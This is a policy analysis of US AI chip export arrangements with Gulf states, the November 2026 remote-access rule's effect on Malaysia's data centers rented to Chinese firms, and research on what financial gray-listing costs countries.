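US export rules sort countries into groups that determine which goods need a license. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department removed the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and moved it to Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close allies. The UAE is the only member of A:5 that doesn't belong to the multilateral export control regimes, and neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is in the group, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

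The new status does not by itself free AI chips from licensing, as Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* explains. A buyer must also be on a list of approved recipients, which the department published with the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The list includes:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies in general
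- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no limit on how many chips listed companies may buy. The Commerce Department also intends to look favorably on license applications that involve MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. Listed companies also have fewer mandatory filings with the US committee that screens foreign investment (Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*).

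For G42 and Core42, the exemption expires on 6 April 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they have to apply to keep it.

The UAE agreed to very little new oversight. It reaffirmed its promise of matching investment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The bureau, which administers US export controls, also cited the country's support in the war with Iran, which had begun in February. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

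The most generous of these agreements seems to have been largely a reward for military help. Paraguay or Bhutan could not offer anything comparable, even if they accepted every security condition. Saudi Arabia is probably a better guide to what a state can get with compliance and money but without an air campaign. It still has only licenses, which the United States can revoke for a particular product or user. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that these licenses "may be ephemeral".

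### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Qatar received much more than Saudi Arabia. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate.

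Running 300,000 chips takes 0.7 to 1 GW, depending on the model, or 11 to 16 percent of Qatar's electricity. At the chip prices used earlier, the chips would cost $16 billion to $38 billion. QAI's share is almost three times what G42 and Humain each received a year earlier.

Qatar has said less about what it gave in return. The Commerce Department says the agreement follows from a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes investment in the United States. A Qatari statement mentions reciprocal investment, but Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* noted that the state news agency gave no sums, sites or timetable. Qatar had also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains, in January. On 15 November it signed the group's declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

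### What is known about the conditions

| Condition | What is public | What the public statements leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | G42 and Humain must report to the US government, which monitors compliance | What they report, how often, and whether inspectors can enter |
| Physical and cyber security | The Qatar deal has rules on both physical and remote access | The standards, and who tests whether a site meets them |
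| Customer checks | Qatar's data centers must verify who their customers are | Whether they also record how much compute each customer uses |
| Chinese links | G42 promised to divest from Huawei; Humain vowed not to buy from it | The exact terms against diversion, and the penalties |
| American operators | They would receive 80 percent of the UAE's planned chips and two-thirds of Qatar's | What happens if they don't want that many |
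| Investment | The UAE must match spending on AI infrastructure | How the two governments count it |

Like US export controls in general, the public conditions govern who gets access and don't restrict what anyone may train. The same system would also help enforce a limit on training, because a data center that already checks its customers and reports to an outside government would only need to add each customer's compute use to its records.

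The limits on Chinese links seem to restrict particular companies more than countries. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and Emirati sovereign funds still invest in China, according to Park. Domino Theory's *Nvidia's AI Chips Finding New Customers* reported that in December 2025, a month after G42's approval, the Chinese air force announced it would take part in joint training in the UAE.

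Reserving a share of the chips for American operators is probably the most effective condition. The US government can punish Microsoft at home for what happens in its Emirati data centers, so it depends less on Emirati inspectors. But the host then earns little more than rent from most of the chips.

### Access in exchange for oversight

The US government can bargain this way because chips wear out and the host keeps needing new ones, which the US can withhold if the host breaks the rules. Supporters think the arrangement can be extended to other countries. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and counts a regulatory precedent among the benefits of the November 2025 approvals. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the Emirati ambassador wrote that the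 two countries were setting a "Gold Standard" for securing chips and models.

The Qatar deal is some evidence for this view. Qatar became the third Gulf state to accept similar conditions, and the US government was more specific in public about what Qatar's covered. An agreement on training limits could copy this structure, under which only hosts that admit inspectors would get chips.

According to Tom's Hardware, officials and legislators complained in 2025 that the UAE accord lacked precise safeguards, and some thought the United States had raised the annual limit from a proposed 100,000 chips to 500,000 without asking for tighter security. After the July rule, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a great partner on Iran "doesn't necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure".

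Just Security argues that the July rule gave away control over compute, one of the United States' most valuable assets, for very little. G42 could now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on its earlier purchases. The United States had also used the licenses for those purchases to limit Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centers, and the article warns that this protection will disappear too.

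The warning about remote access is now partly out of date. The US rule of November 2026 requires authorization for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies anywhere in the world, and it can apply to chips already installed (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The July rule didn't exempt anyone on its list from controls on how chips are used, and the November rule is such a control, so G42 appears to need permission before serving large Chinese customers.

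The argument about leverage is stronger. A host licensed for 35,000 chips risks losing the next 35,000 if it cheats, whereas a host with no cap on its orders could stock up first and break the rules later. The April 2027 deadline limits this somewhat, because nine months is too short to fill a 5 GW campus.

### Allegations about private dealings

Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and controls G42. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale, according to Hindustan Times.

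Some Democrats allege that this investment influenced the chip approvals. At a House committee hearing in July, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement smelled "like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Senator Elizabeth Warren also linked the stake to G42's license-free access and to the promise of favorable treatment for MGX.

The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty executives. He called the rule "one of the most significant achievements of the administration".

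The timing doesn't show whether the allegation is true. The stake came before both approvals, but so did the $1.4 trillion pledge, and the war came before the more generous approval. If the allegation were true, the agreements would be weaker evidence of what a host can get for accepting security conditions, since other hosts might not be able to make such a payment and a later US government might not honor what it bought.

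### What could end the bargain

The July rule doesn't define what G42 and Core42 must do to become American companies by the deadline. They might have to move their headquarters, accept an American parent or sell shares. Hindustan Times cites people familiar with the talks who say Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to be mostly owned by American investors. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring. A sale would bring in money, but the UAE would give up control of the company it built to have its own AI.

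Congress may also investigate the approvals. Democrats said they would do so if they won the midterm elections, and they will control both chambers from January 2027. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he found a complete reversal hard to imagine, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other.

On 20 November 2026 Trump said American companies that build AI data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reported that he gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his own officials. He also didn't say what legal power he would use to impose it. Congress has the power to tax, and it is unclear how far existing presidential powers would reach, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).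 Three days later his Commerce Department agreed to authorize 200,000 chips for American-run sites in Qatar.

In the Carnegie model, a 100 MW site in the UAE was worth about $350 million, or 3.5 percent, more before the war than one in the United States. A one-time tax of 7 percent on a site that costs $4.7 billion would be enough to cancel that advantage. The National suggests that Emirati and Saudi companies could replace American ones that stayed away. They would still need American chips, though, and most of those would go to American operators under the planned allocations.

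In March 2026, strikes hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE and damaged two of its data-center zones there. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data and services that customers had kept only in one of those zones. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed one Bahrain site had supplied intelligence to the US military. It has also threatened Stargate UAE in a video.

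Consultants told Forbes that advanced security measures can account for up to 5 percent of construction costs, according to EnterpriseAM. At $15 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and power equipment, that is up to $750 million per gigawatt. This is affordable, but the measures don't stop missiles. Just Security's assumed insurance premium of 0.5 percent of capital spending looks low for a country at war. It covers the expected loss only if the annual chance of losing a tenth of the site is no more than 1 in 20.

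American companies make the Gulf's data centers more useful in a war because they can move customers' work to sites on other continents, but their presence may also make the data centers more attractive targets. Construction is continuing regardless, with another 2.2 GW being built in the Middle East on top of roughly 1 GW of existing data-center capacity.

### Would a Gulf state gain by leaving?

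Suppose a state-owned company has 100,000 chips and can expect 100,000 more each year if the country keeps to the agreement. If the country leaves the agreement, the company gets no new chips but can rent its old ones to excluded buyers for a third more than the ordinary price. The table shows what the company would earn above a normal return over five years, using the earlier cost figures and assuming that chips last five years and are always in use.

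| Choice | Ordinary rent of $3 | Ordinary rent of $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, with 100,000 more chips a year | $6.0bn | $32bn |
| Stay, with 50,000 more chips a year | $4.0bn | $21bn |
| Leave, and charge a third more | $6.4bn | $18bn |

At $5 the state should clearly stay, because lawful business is so profitable that additional chips are worth more than a premium. At $3 the choices are close, and leaving looks better if only half the promised chips arrive. Slow approvals like those of 2025 and 2026 therefore weaken the American offer. After five years, however, a state that left would have a building full of worn-out chips instead of the growing business it would have had by staying.

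The calculation also overstates the benefit of leaving because it includes only the company's own chips. The country would lose the American operators, who hold most of the chips under these agreements, and the rent they pay for their buildings. It could also lose updates and spare parts for its own servers. The largest loss might come from a threat to the UAE's investments in the United States or to American air defense during a war. Any serious threat to either would outweigh the gain from leaving. In the least favorable case for staying, that gain is $2.4 billion over five years, or $480 million a year, which is less than 0.05 percent of the more than $1 trillion that the Federal Register reports the UAE has invested in the United States.

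Dependence on American software is easier to escape than dependence on American chips, since a state can run openly available models instead of OpenAI's. AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approvals as Nvidia, and EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training. Gulf investors seem to be keeping other options open. MGX has put more money into a Paris data center anchored by the French AI developer Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing company, but neither investment gives them a replacement for Nvidia.

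Secretly cheating would be more tempting than leaving the agreement, because the state would collect the premium and still receive new chips. It could cheat only with the chips its own company runs, which are a fifth of the UAE's planned total or a third of Qatar's. Immunities like those in the Saudi draft law on AI hubs would make cheating easier if they also kept out American monitors. The United States has an export control officer in the UAE, but what that officer can see inside G42's data centers isn't public.

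## Malaysia's data centers, their Chinese customers and the US rule of November 2026

Unlike the Gulf states, which had to accept American conditions before they could import advanced chips, Malaysia could import them without a US license until November 2026. Its data centers rented computing capacity to Chinese companies that could not buy the same hardware. This is the closest observed case of a state profiting from customers whom another state's rules exclude. But the rentals appeared to be lawful at the time, so Malaysia did not have to defy anyone.

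### Why renting chips abroad looked lawful

US export rules apply when someone ships or transmits goods, software or technology. A company that rents out computing capacity does neither, because the chips stay in its building. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations. Companies relied on this guidance for cloud computing in general.

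In October 2023, BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It didn't explain whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. According to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips, and data centers there sold much of the computing power to China. Chinese companies seemed to have little need to risk smuggling chips into China when they could rent the same chips openly.

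The Biden administration last tried to limit this trade with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses worldwide. American cloud companies could have placed no more than 7 percent of their AI compute in Malaysia, according to Azhar's *Malaysia discussing response to U.S. chip tariffs with companies, minister says*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could also buy chips outright, because BIS was not enforcing its license requirement for them. At the end of May 2026, BIS issued guidance clarifying that the requirement applied. Tom's Hardware (2026) suggests that the subsidiaries' purchases could explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia in 2025.

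Malaysia's own controls targeted smuggling. Importers of AI chips needed no license, but from July 2025 anyone sending American AI chips out of the country needed a permit. Data centers didn't have to disclose who used their machines. The main limit on Chinese customers came from Nvidia, which capped them at 49 percent of the services its cloud partners sold, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

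### How much of the business is Chinese

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. In the first nine months of 2026 the government approved another RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in 86 data-center and cloud projects, which was 35.2 percent of all the investment it approved.

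Companies have built far less data center capacity than has been approved. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, counts 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of 23.5 GW. At full power they would use 206 TWh a year, more than the roughly 190 TWh that Malaysia generates. Some of the 117 are still under construction, and industry estimates put actual capacity at only 1.4 GW.

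Much of this capacity serves Western companies. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle have invested in Malaysia, and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, describes the country's hyperscalers as "generally western-dominated". The United States was the largest source of approved foreign investment in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each. These figures exceed the data-center total, so they must include other industries. An investor's nationality is also a poor guide to who its customers are. A Singapore company may serve mostly Chinese clients, as Megaspeed appears to have done with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex.

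Nobody has a reliable figure for the Chinese share. Industry sources told The Straits Times that about half of the 1.4 GW serves the Chinese market. Other sources in industry and government told the newspaper that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, leases about 90 percent of the computing capacity in Johor. Johor has roughly 60 percent of the country's data centers. If it also has 60 percent of the capacity, ByteDance alone would lease about 54 percent of the national total.

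The 90 percent figure looks too high. A source familiar with DayOne, one of the largest operators, said that TikTok accounted for less than 40 percent of its bookings and that four of its five largest customers were not Asian. An estimate of half is more plausible, but it is based on unnamed people's impressions. The trade ministry can't check this estimate. As of 24 November, it still had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

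Chinese tenants also don't necessarily use restricted chips. The source close to DayOne said TikTok used DayOne's data centers to run ordinary processors, which handle websites and video services and don't fall under the AI chip rules. The restricted business is therefore smaller than 0.7 GW, perhaps much smaller.

Even if all 0.7 GW powered AI chips, the Malaysian state would collect only about $145 million a year in the earlier middle case. Any premium these customers paid would mostly have gone to the chips' owners, so Malaysia seems to have profited mainly from how much data center space Chinese companies filled.

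### What the November rule restricts

BIS released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the US government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

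The central provision requires a license when a seller knows that its chips will go to a data center that rents, or plans to rent, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or one of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. As few as 223 B300s exceed this limit. They would fill 28 servers, worth $22 million to $34 million at December's US prices. The rule applies worldwide, so it covers the Japanese site where Tencent is reportedly the client. The 5,000 B200s there have 15 times the capacity allowed without a license.

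The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad points out in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that it is unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. If ten Chinese companies each rented 100 B300s in one building, each company would have 5.4 million TPP, less than half the limit, but together they would have 54 million. The answer could determine whether data centers can still lawfully rent to small Chinese customers.

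A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. BIS says it wrote the ownership checks to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The rule also covers a customer with no Chinese owner if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A Singapore startup that rented chips in Johor to build a model for Alibaba could therefore trigger the license requirement.

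Enforcement depends on chip sellers. A seller must obtain the results of the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center declines or is unable to provide "information sufficient to verify compliance", BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. A data center that keeps its customers secret could therefore be unable to buy chips, even if the host government doesn't require it to identify them. This weakens the advantage of a host that attracts excluded buyers by not requiring records.

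The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS will decide case by case and consider how well each country controls its exports and cooperates with American enforcement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS will normally approve license applications for the UAE and for two other groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Applications for Malaysia get no such presumption of approval. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

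American companies don't need this second license if the exporter files monthly reports. The table shows how the two requirements combine for a data center in Malaysia.

| Chip owner and customers | License for new chips? | Can it keep serving these customers? |
|---|---|---|
| American owner, no Chinese customers | No | Yes |
| American owner, Chinese customers above the limit | Yes | Only with a license |
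| Local owner, no Chinese customers | Yes | Yes |
| Local owner, Chinese customers below the limit | Yes | Yes, unless they use most of the site's compute |
| Local owner, Chinese customers above the limit | Yes | Only with a license |

A Malaysian landlord can avoid most of these requirements by renting to Microsoft or Oracle, which can bring in their own chips, but a Malaysian company that wants to own chips needs a license even if all its customers are local hospitals. The rule therefore favors American cloud companies over local ones.

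The rule's one exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that choose which video a user sees next. This could protect part of TikTok's business in Johor, but it doesn't cover any system that generates text, images or software. The exemption is also uncertain because, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, the rule's introduction seems to require a license for recommender systems after 90 days.

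Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license. AnJie Broad stresses that applying by then is not enough. An operator still waiting for an answer on that date would have to stop the service or risk fines, losing supply or being put on the US trade blacklist. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

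BIS also warns governments that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower export-control status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Import restrictions would affect industries unrelated to data centers.

The rule apparently still allows a Chinese company to rent the same chips inside the United States, because chips in an American building have never been exported. The National Law Review commentary draws this conclusion from the rule's wording and its definition of a transfer. Some of the demand that Malaysia loses could therefore move to American data centers.

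### The claim that such rental was never lawful

BIS maintains that some of this business was illegal all along. It writes in the rule's introduction that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited only to exports" whose named recipient is a restricted company. In BIS's view, chips were also "for" a Chinese company if it bought them indirectly or used more than 50 percent of a data center's computing capacity. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS wants companies that violated the control to report themselves.

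Several lawyers find this hard to reconcile with the earlier record. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. BIS would hardly have needed the bill if it already had that authority. The firm also thinks the new rule may go beyond existing law, because it regulates services that foreign companies provide as well as chip exports. The National Law Review commentary treats the retroactive claim as a trick, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a gap in the old rules.

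The claim has some merit, however. If a Malaysian company buys a cluster because one Chinese customer has promised to rent nearly all of it, "for an entity" is a reasonable description of the purchase. Even if the claim is right, the new rule would still have a purpose, since it also covers Chinese customers who use less than half of a site. A cloud partner that kept to Nvidia's cap of 49 percent would have been just below the 50 percent test. But BIS did little for three years to correct the belief that renting was lawful, and companies invested billions on that basis.

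An operator that served mostly Chinese customers must now choose between reporting itself, which means admitting to breaking a rule it may not have broken, and staying silent, which risks a heavier penalty later. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything. The legal status of such business can depend on how a foreign agency later interprets its own rules, so a host state's companies may face penalties for work they have already been paid for.

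### The blacklisting of Megaspeed

On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department added seven companies to its Entity List, the US trade blacklist. They were Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and four companies linked to Megaspeed, including Speedmatrix in Malaysia. Anyone sending them goods covered by US export rules now needs a license, which the department will normally refuse, as Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reported.

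The department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced hardware to unauthorized users. Diverting hardware is a different accusation from renting out computing capacity, and a listing doesn't require proof in court. Megaspeed had said a week earlier that its business was lawful and complied with US export controls. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to "seek all legal avenues", according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

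CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reported that US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In that time the company recorded contract approvals worth billions of dollars, took Apex's deposit and agreed to its lease with YTL in Johor. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded that the department explain the delay. A host that expects enforcement to take two years could earn most of what it wants from a short contract before any penalty.

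### Malaysia's response

On 10 November, Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry denied that it had cleared the company and began checking customs records for chips that had left the country. By 18 November, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix.

On that day Johari also told data-center operators to follow the US rule. "If you are not prepared to comply, then you should not operate in Malaysia," he said. The government promised to explain the requirements to all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified them, and asked American officials how the licenses would apply to services for third parties. After the blacklisting, the trade ministry instructed Malaysia's investment agency to tell operators not to host or serve the listed companies. On 25 November,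 Amir also promised compliance and said he expected the talks to reach common ground, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

Malaysia did not accept every American claim. Johari said he had seen no documents showing that tenants had re-exported chips, and that the government could not "simply accuse" them. Officials also said that one of the three companies the United States had listed as Malaysian was not. One of the three names begins with PT, the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, which may explain the mistake.

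Complying with the US rule will be harder than promising to comply. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import that fall under US export controls. The US list of controlled chips would therefore determine which chips Malaysian law requires companies to report. The digital ministry expects to bring its data-center bill to parliament in 2027, possibly after the February deadline for existing services. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

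For now, Malaysia's government is willing to check but has limited means of doing so. The US rule partly compensates by requiring chip sellers to collect the information. That works for data centers that want new chips, but an operator that already has enough has less need to answer a seller's questions.

### What Malaysia stood to lose

The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated on 19 November that the rule could, in the worst case, lower the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, or a little under $1 billion in an economy of roughly RM2 trillion. The worst case assumes that data centers suffer six months of disruption and builders postpone 25 percent of the capacity under construction. CIMB expects Malaysia to lose more than any other country in Southeast Asia because it has the most AI capacity in operation.

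The estimate is small for an economy that grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, partly because most of the spending goes on imported chips. If the losses simply doubled with a full year of disruption and half of construction postponed, they would still be under 0.4 percentage points. But CIMB assumes a temporary interruption and doesn't include a permanent loss of Chinese customers or restrictions on Malaysia's other exports.

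Investors reacted more strongly. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value, or about $1.3 billion, in the week of 10 November, before the rule came out. That is more than the total value of Megaspeed's lease with the group, so investors were probably worried about more than one tenant. A banking executive in Kuala Lumpur said his institution had put new data-center deals on hold and expected three to six months of uncertainty. DayOne postponed its plans to go public. A former project manager in the industry thought up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built, but Lee Ting Han, a Johor state official, did not expect widespread cancellations.

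These losses help explain why Malaysia complied so quickly, but the rest of its trade with the United States was probably at least as important. In 2024 it sold the United States $16.2 billion of semiconductors, nearly a fifth of all US chip imports, according to Azhar. By a rough calculation using AMRO's broad measure of domestic income, 0.7 GW of Chinese business would be worth about $1.6 billion a year to Malaysia. Against that, the other 0.7 GW would be worth the same, and the chip exports would add $3.2 billion if a fifth of their value stays in the country.

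Malaysia would then risk $4.8 billion of lawful income to keep $1.6 billion of Chinese business. Defiance would pay only if the chance of losing the lawful income were below one in three. If operators refilled half of the Chinese tenants' space with other customers, compliance would cost only $0.8 billion, and the threshold would fall to one in six. The income figures are rough, especially the share of export value that stays in Malaysia. They also leave out American investment in other industries, and including it would make defiance look worse.

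A state with no chip exports and no Western tenants would have almost nothing to lose by defying the US rule except access to new chips. It could keep renting out the chips it had, and a threat to restrict its exports would matter little if it sold almost nothing to the United States. Malaysia's quick compliance is therefore no evidence that such a state would comply. Malaysia also never openly invited customers it knew the rules excluded. It accepted Chinese customers while renting to them looked lawful, and promised to comply once Washington said it wasn't.

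## What being blacklisted costs a country

No international body has listed a country as an AI compute haven, so measurements of what listing costs a country come from money laundering and tax lists. The most studied are the Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) money laundering lists. Its gray list names countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses in their rules, and carries no formal penalty. Its blacklist names countries that have not cooperated, and the FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against them. In February 2021, the gray list had 19 countries and the blacklist had only two, Iran and North Korea, according to Kida and Paetzold's International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021).

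At least seven of the fifteen possible hosts compared earlier have been on the gray list: Ethiopia, Guyana, Laos, Mauritius, Paraguay, Qatar, and Trinidad and Tobago. Qatar stayed on it for eight months and Laos for four years.

### How a listing costs money

Lenders charge more when a country looks riskier, and some use the list as a shortcut for judging risk. On the $26 billion of chips and buildings at a 1 GW site, one extra percentage point of interest would cost the operator more than the $207 million a year that the host state receives in the earlier middle case. Public lenders may also lend less. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, cites research that links gray-listing to less development aid and less lending by multilateral banks.

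A listing can also cut a country's links to foreign banks. A bank in a small country usually can't move dollars on its own, so it keeps an account with a large foreign bank, called a correspondent, that sends and receives payments for it. After a listing, the correspondent has to check these payments more closely, and it may close the account if the checks cost more than the account earns. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks update the country ratings in their software only when the FATF publishes its list. The software then sends more payments to staff for manual checks. A data-center operator would face these checks when it paid for spare parts or collected rent from abroad.

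Blacklisting may cost a well-governed host more than a poorly governed one. Stebunovs (2025) finds in *Clean Money, High Costs?* that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement.

Foreign companies may cancel or postpone investments because they expect slower payments or fear harsher penalties later. This can hurt industries unrelated to the reason for the listing.

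An AI blacklist might restrict trade directly, which financial blacklists rarely do. The treaty proposals described earlier would ban chip exports to non-members, and the United States has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of its November 2026 rule. Suppose a state sells $10 billion of goods a year to the treaty's members and a restriction cuts those sales by a tenth, or $1 billion. If the exporters find no other buyers, and 40 percent of the lost sales would have stayed in the country as wages, profits and taxes, national income falls by $400 million a year.

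Complying with the standards also has costs. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny find in *No Country for Dirty Money?* that stronger money-laundering rules reduce trade between pairs of countries by 4 percent, mostly in goods that criminals can use to disguise payments. But foreign direct investment rises by 8 percent, so a country that adopts the rules probably benefits too.

### A fall in inflows of 7.6 percent of GDP

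Kida and Paetzold studied 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies, from 2000 to 2017. Missing data reduced their main analysis to 81 countries, 28 of which had been on the gray list. They estimate that listing lowers foreign capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5 percent.

The percentages are shares of quarterly GDP. A country with an annual GDP of $40 billion produces about $10 billion a quarter, so its inflows would be $760 million lower in each quarter around the listing.

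| Type of inflow | What it includes | Fall, as a share of quarterly GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct investment | Foreign companies building or buying businesses | 3.0% |
| Portfolio investment | Foreign purchases of shares and bonds | 2.9% |
| Other investment | Mostly loans and trade credit | 3.6% |
| – to banks | | 2.0% |
| – to other private borrowers | | 2.4% |
| – to the official sector | | 0.9% |
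| **All inflows** | | **7.6%** |

The parts add up to more than the total because the researchers estimated each one separately.

The main difficulty in measuring a listing's effect is that a weak economy or a global panic could drive investors away at the same time. To account for this, Kida and Paetzold began with 37 economic indicators, such as exchange rates, credit ratings and US interest rates. Adding squares, changes over time and combinations of these gave them 2,842 variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used lasso, a machine-learning method for dropping variables that explain little, once to find the variables that predict inflows and again to find those that predict listing. The final regression estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets constant.

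The result is statistically strong, but its size depends on how many quarters count as the time of listing. The main estimate, a fall of 7.6 percent, covers three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. The fall is 4.8 percent with one quarter on each side and 8.2 percent with four. Listings are also rare, making up about 0.7 percent of the observations. During the 2008 financial crisis, about a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in the data had a quarterly fall larger than 7.6 percent, so the estimated effect of gray-listing is comparable to that of a serious financial shock.

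In a simpler comparison from the same paper, inflows fell by just over 6 percent of GDP in the quarter of the listing and then rebounded. The money residents sent abroad also fell that quarter by around 3 percent of GDP, which offset about half of the loss. A small part of the missing inflow seems to have moved to informal channels that official statistics don't record.

### Studies that find small effects or none

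Lagarda and Verastegui's newer estimates are much lower. In data for 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the gray list, inflows of capital and bank payments fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Capital inflows fell by 2.6 percent when estimated with the same lasso method Kida and Paetzold used, and by 2.3 percent with a more flexible one. The sudden drop at the moment of publication was 1.4 percent.

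*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) looked at payments instead of investment, using records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions. Countries on the gray list received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. The study found only limited evidence of an effect on trade. It measured the number of payments rather than their value, so a country could lose many small ones without losing much money.

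Some studies find that blacklisting has no effect on capital flows. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) examined 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and found that listing generally carried no stigma. An earlier study by the political scientist Julia Morse had found that bank inflows fell by 15 to 16 percent, but only 10 of its 39 countries had been on the list. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) re-ran similar models with more complete data, and the effect disappeared.

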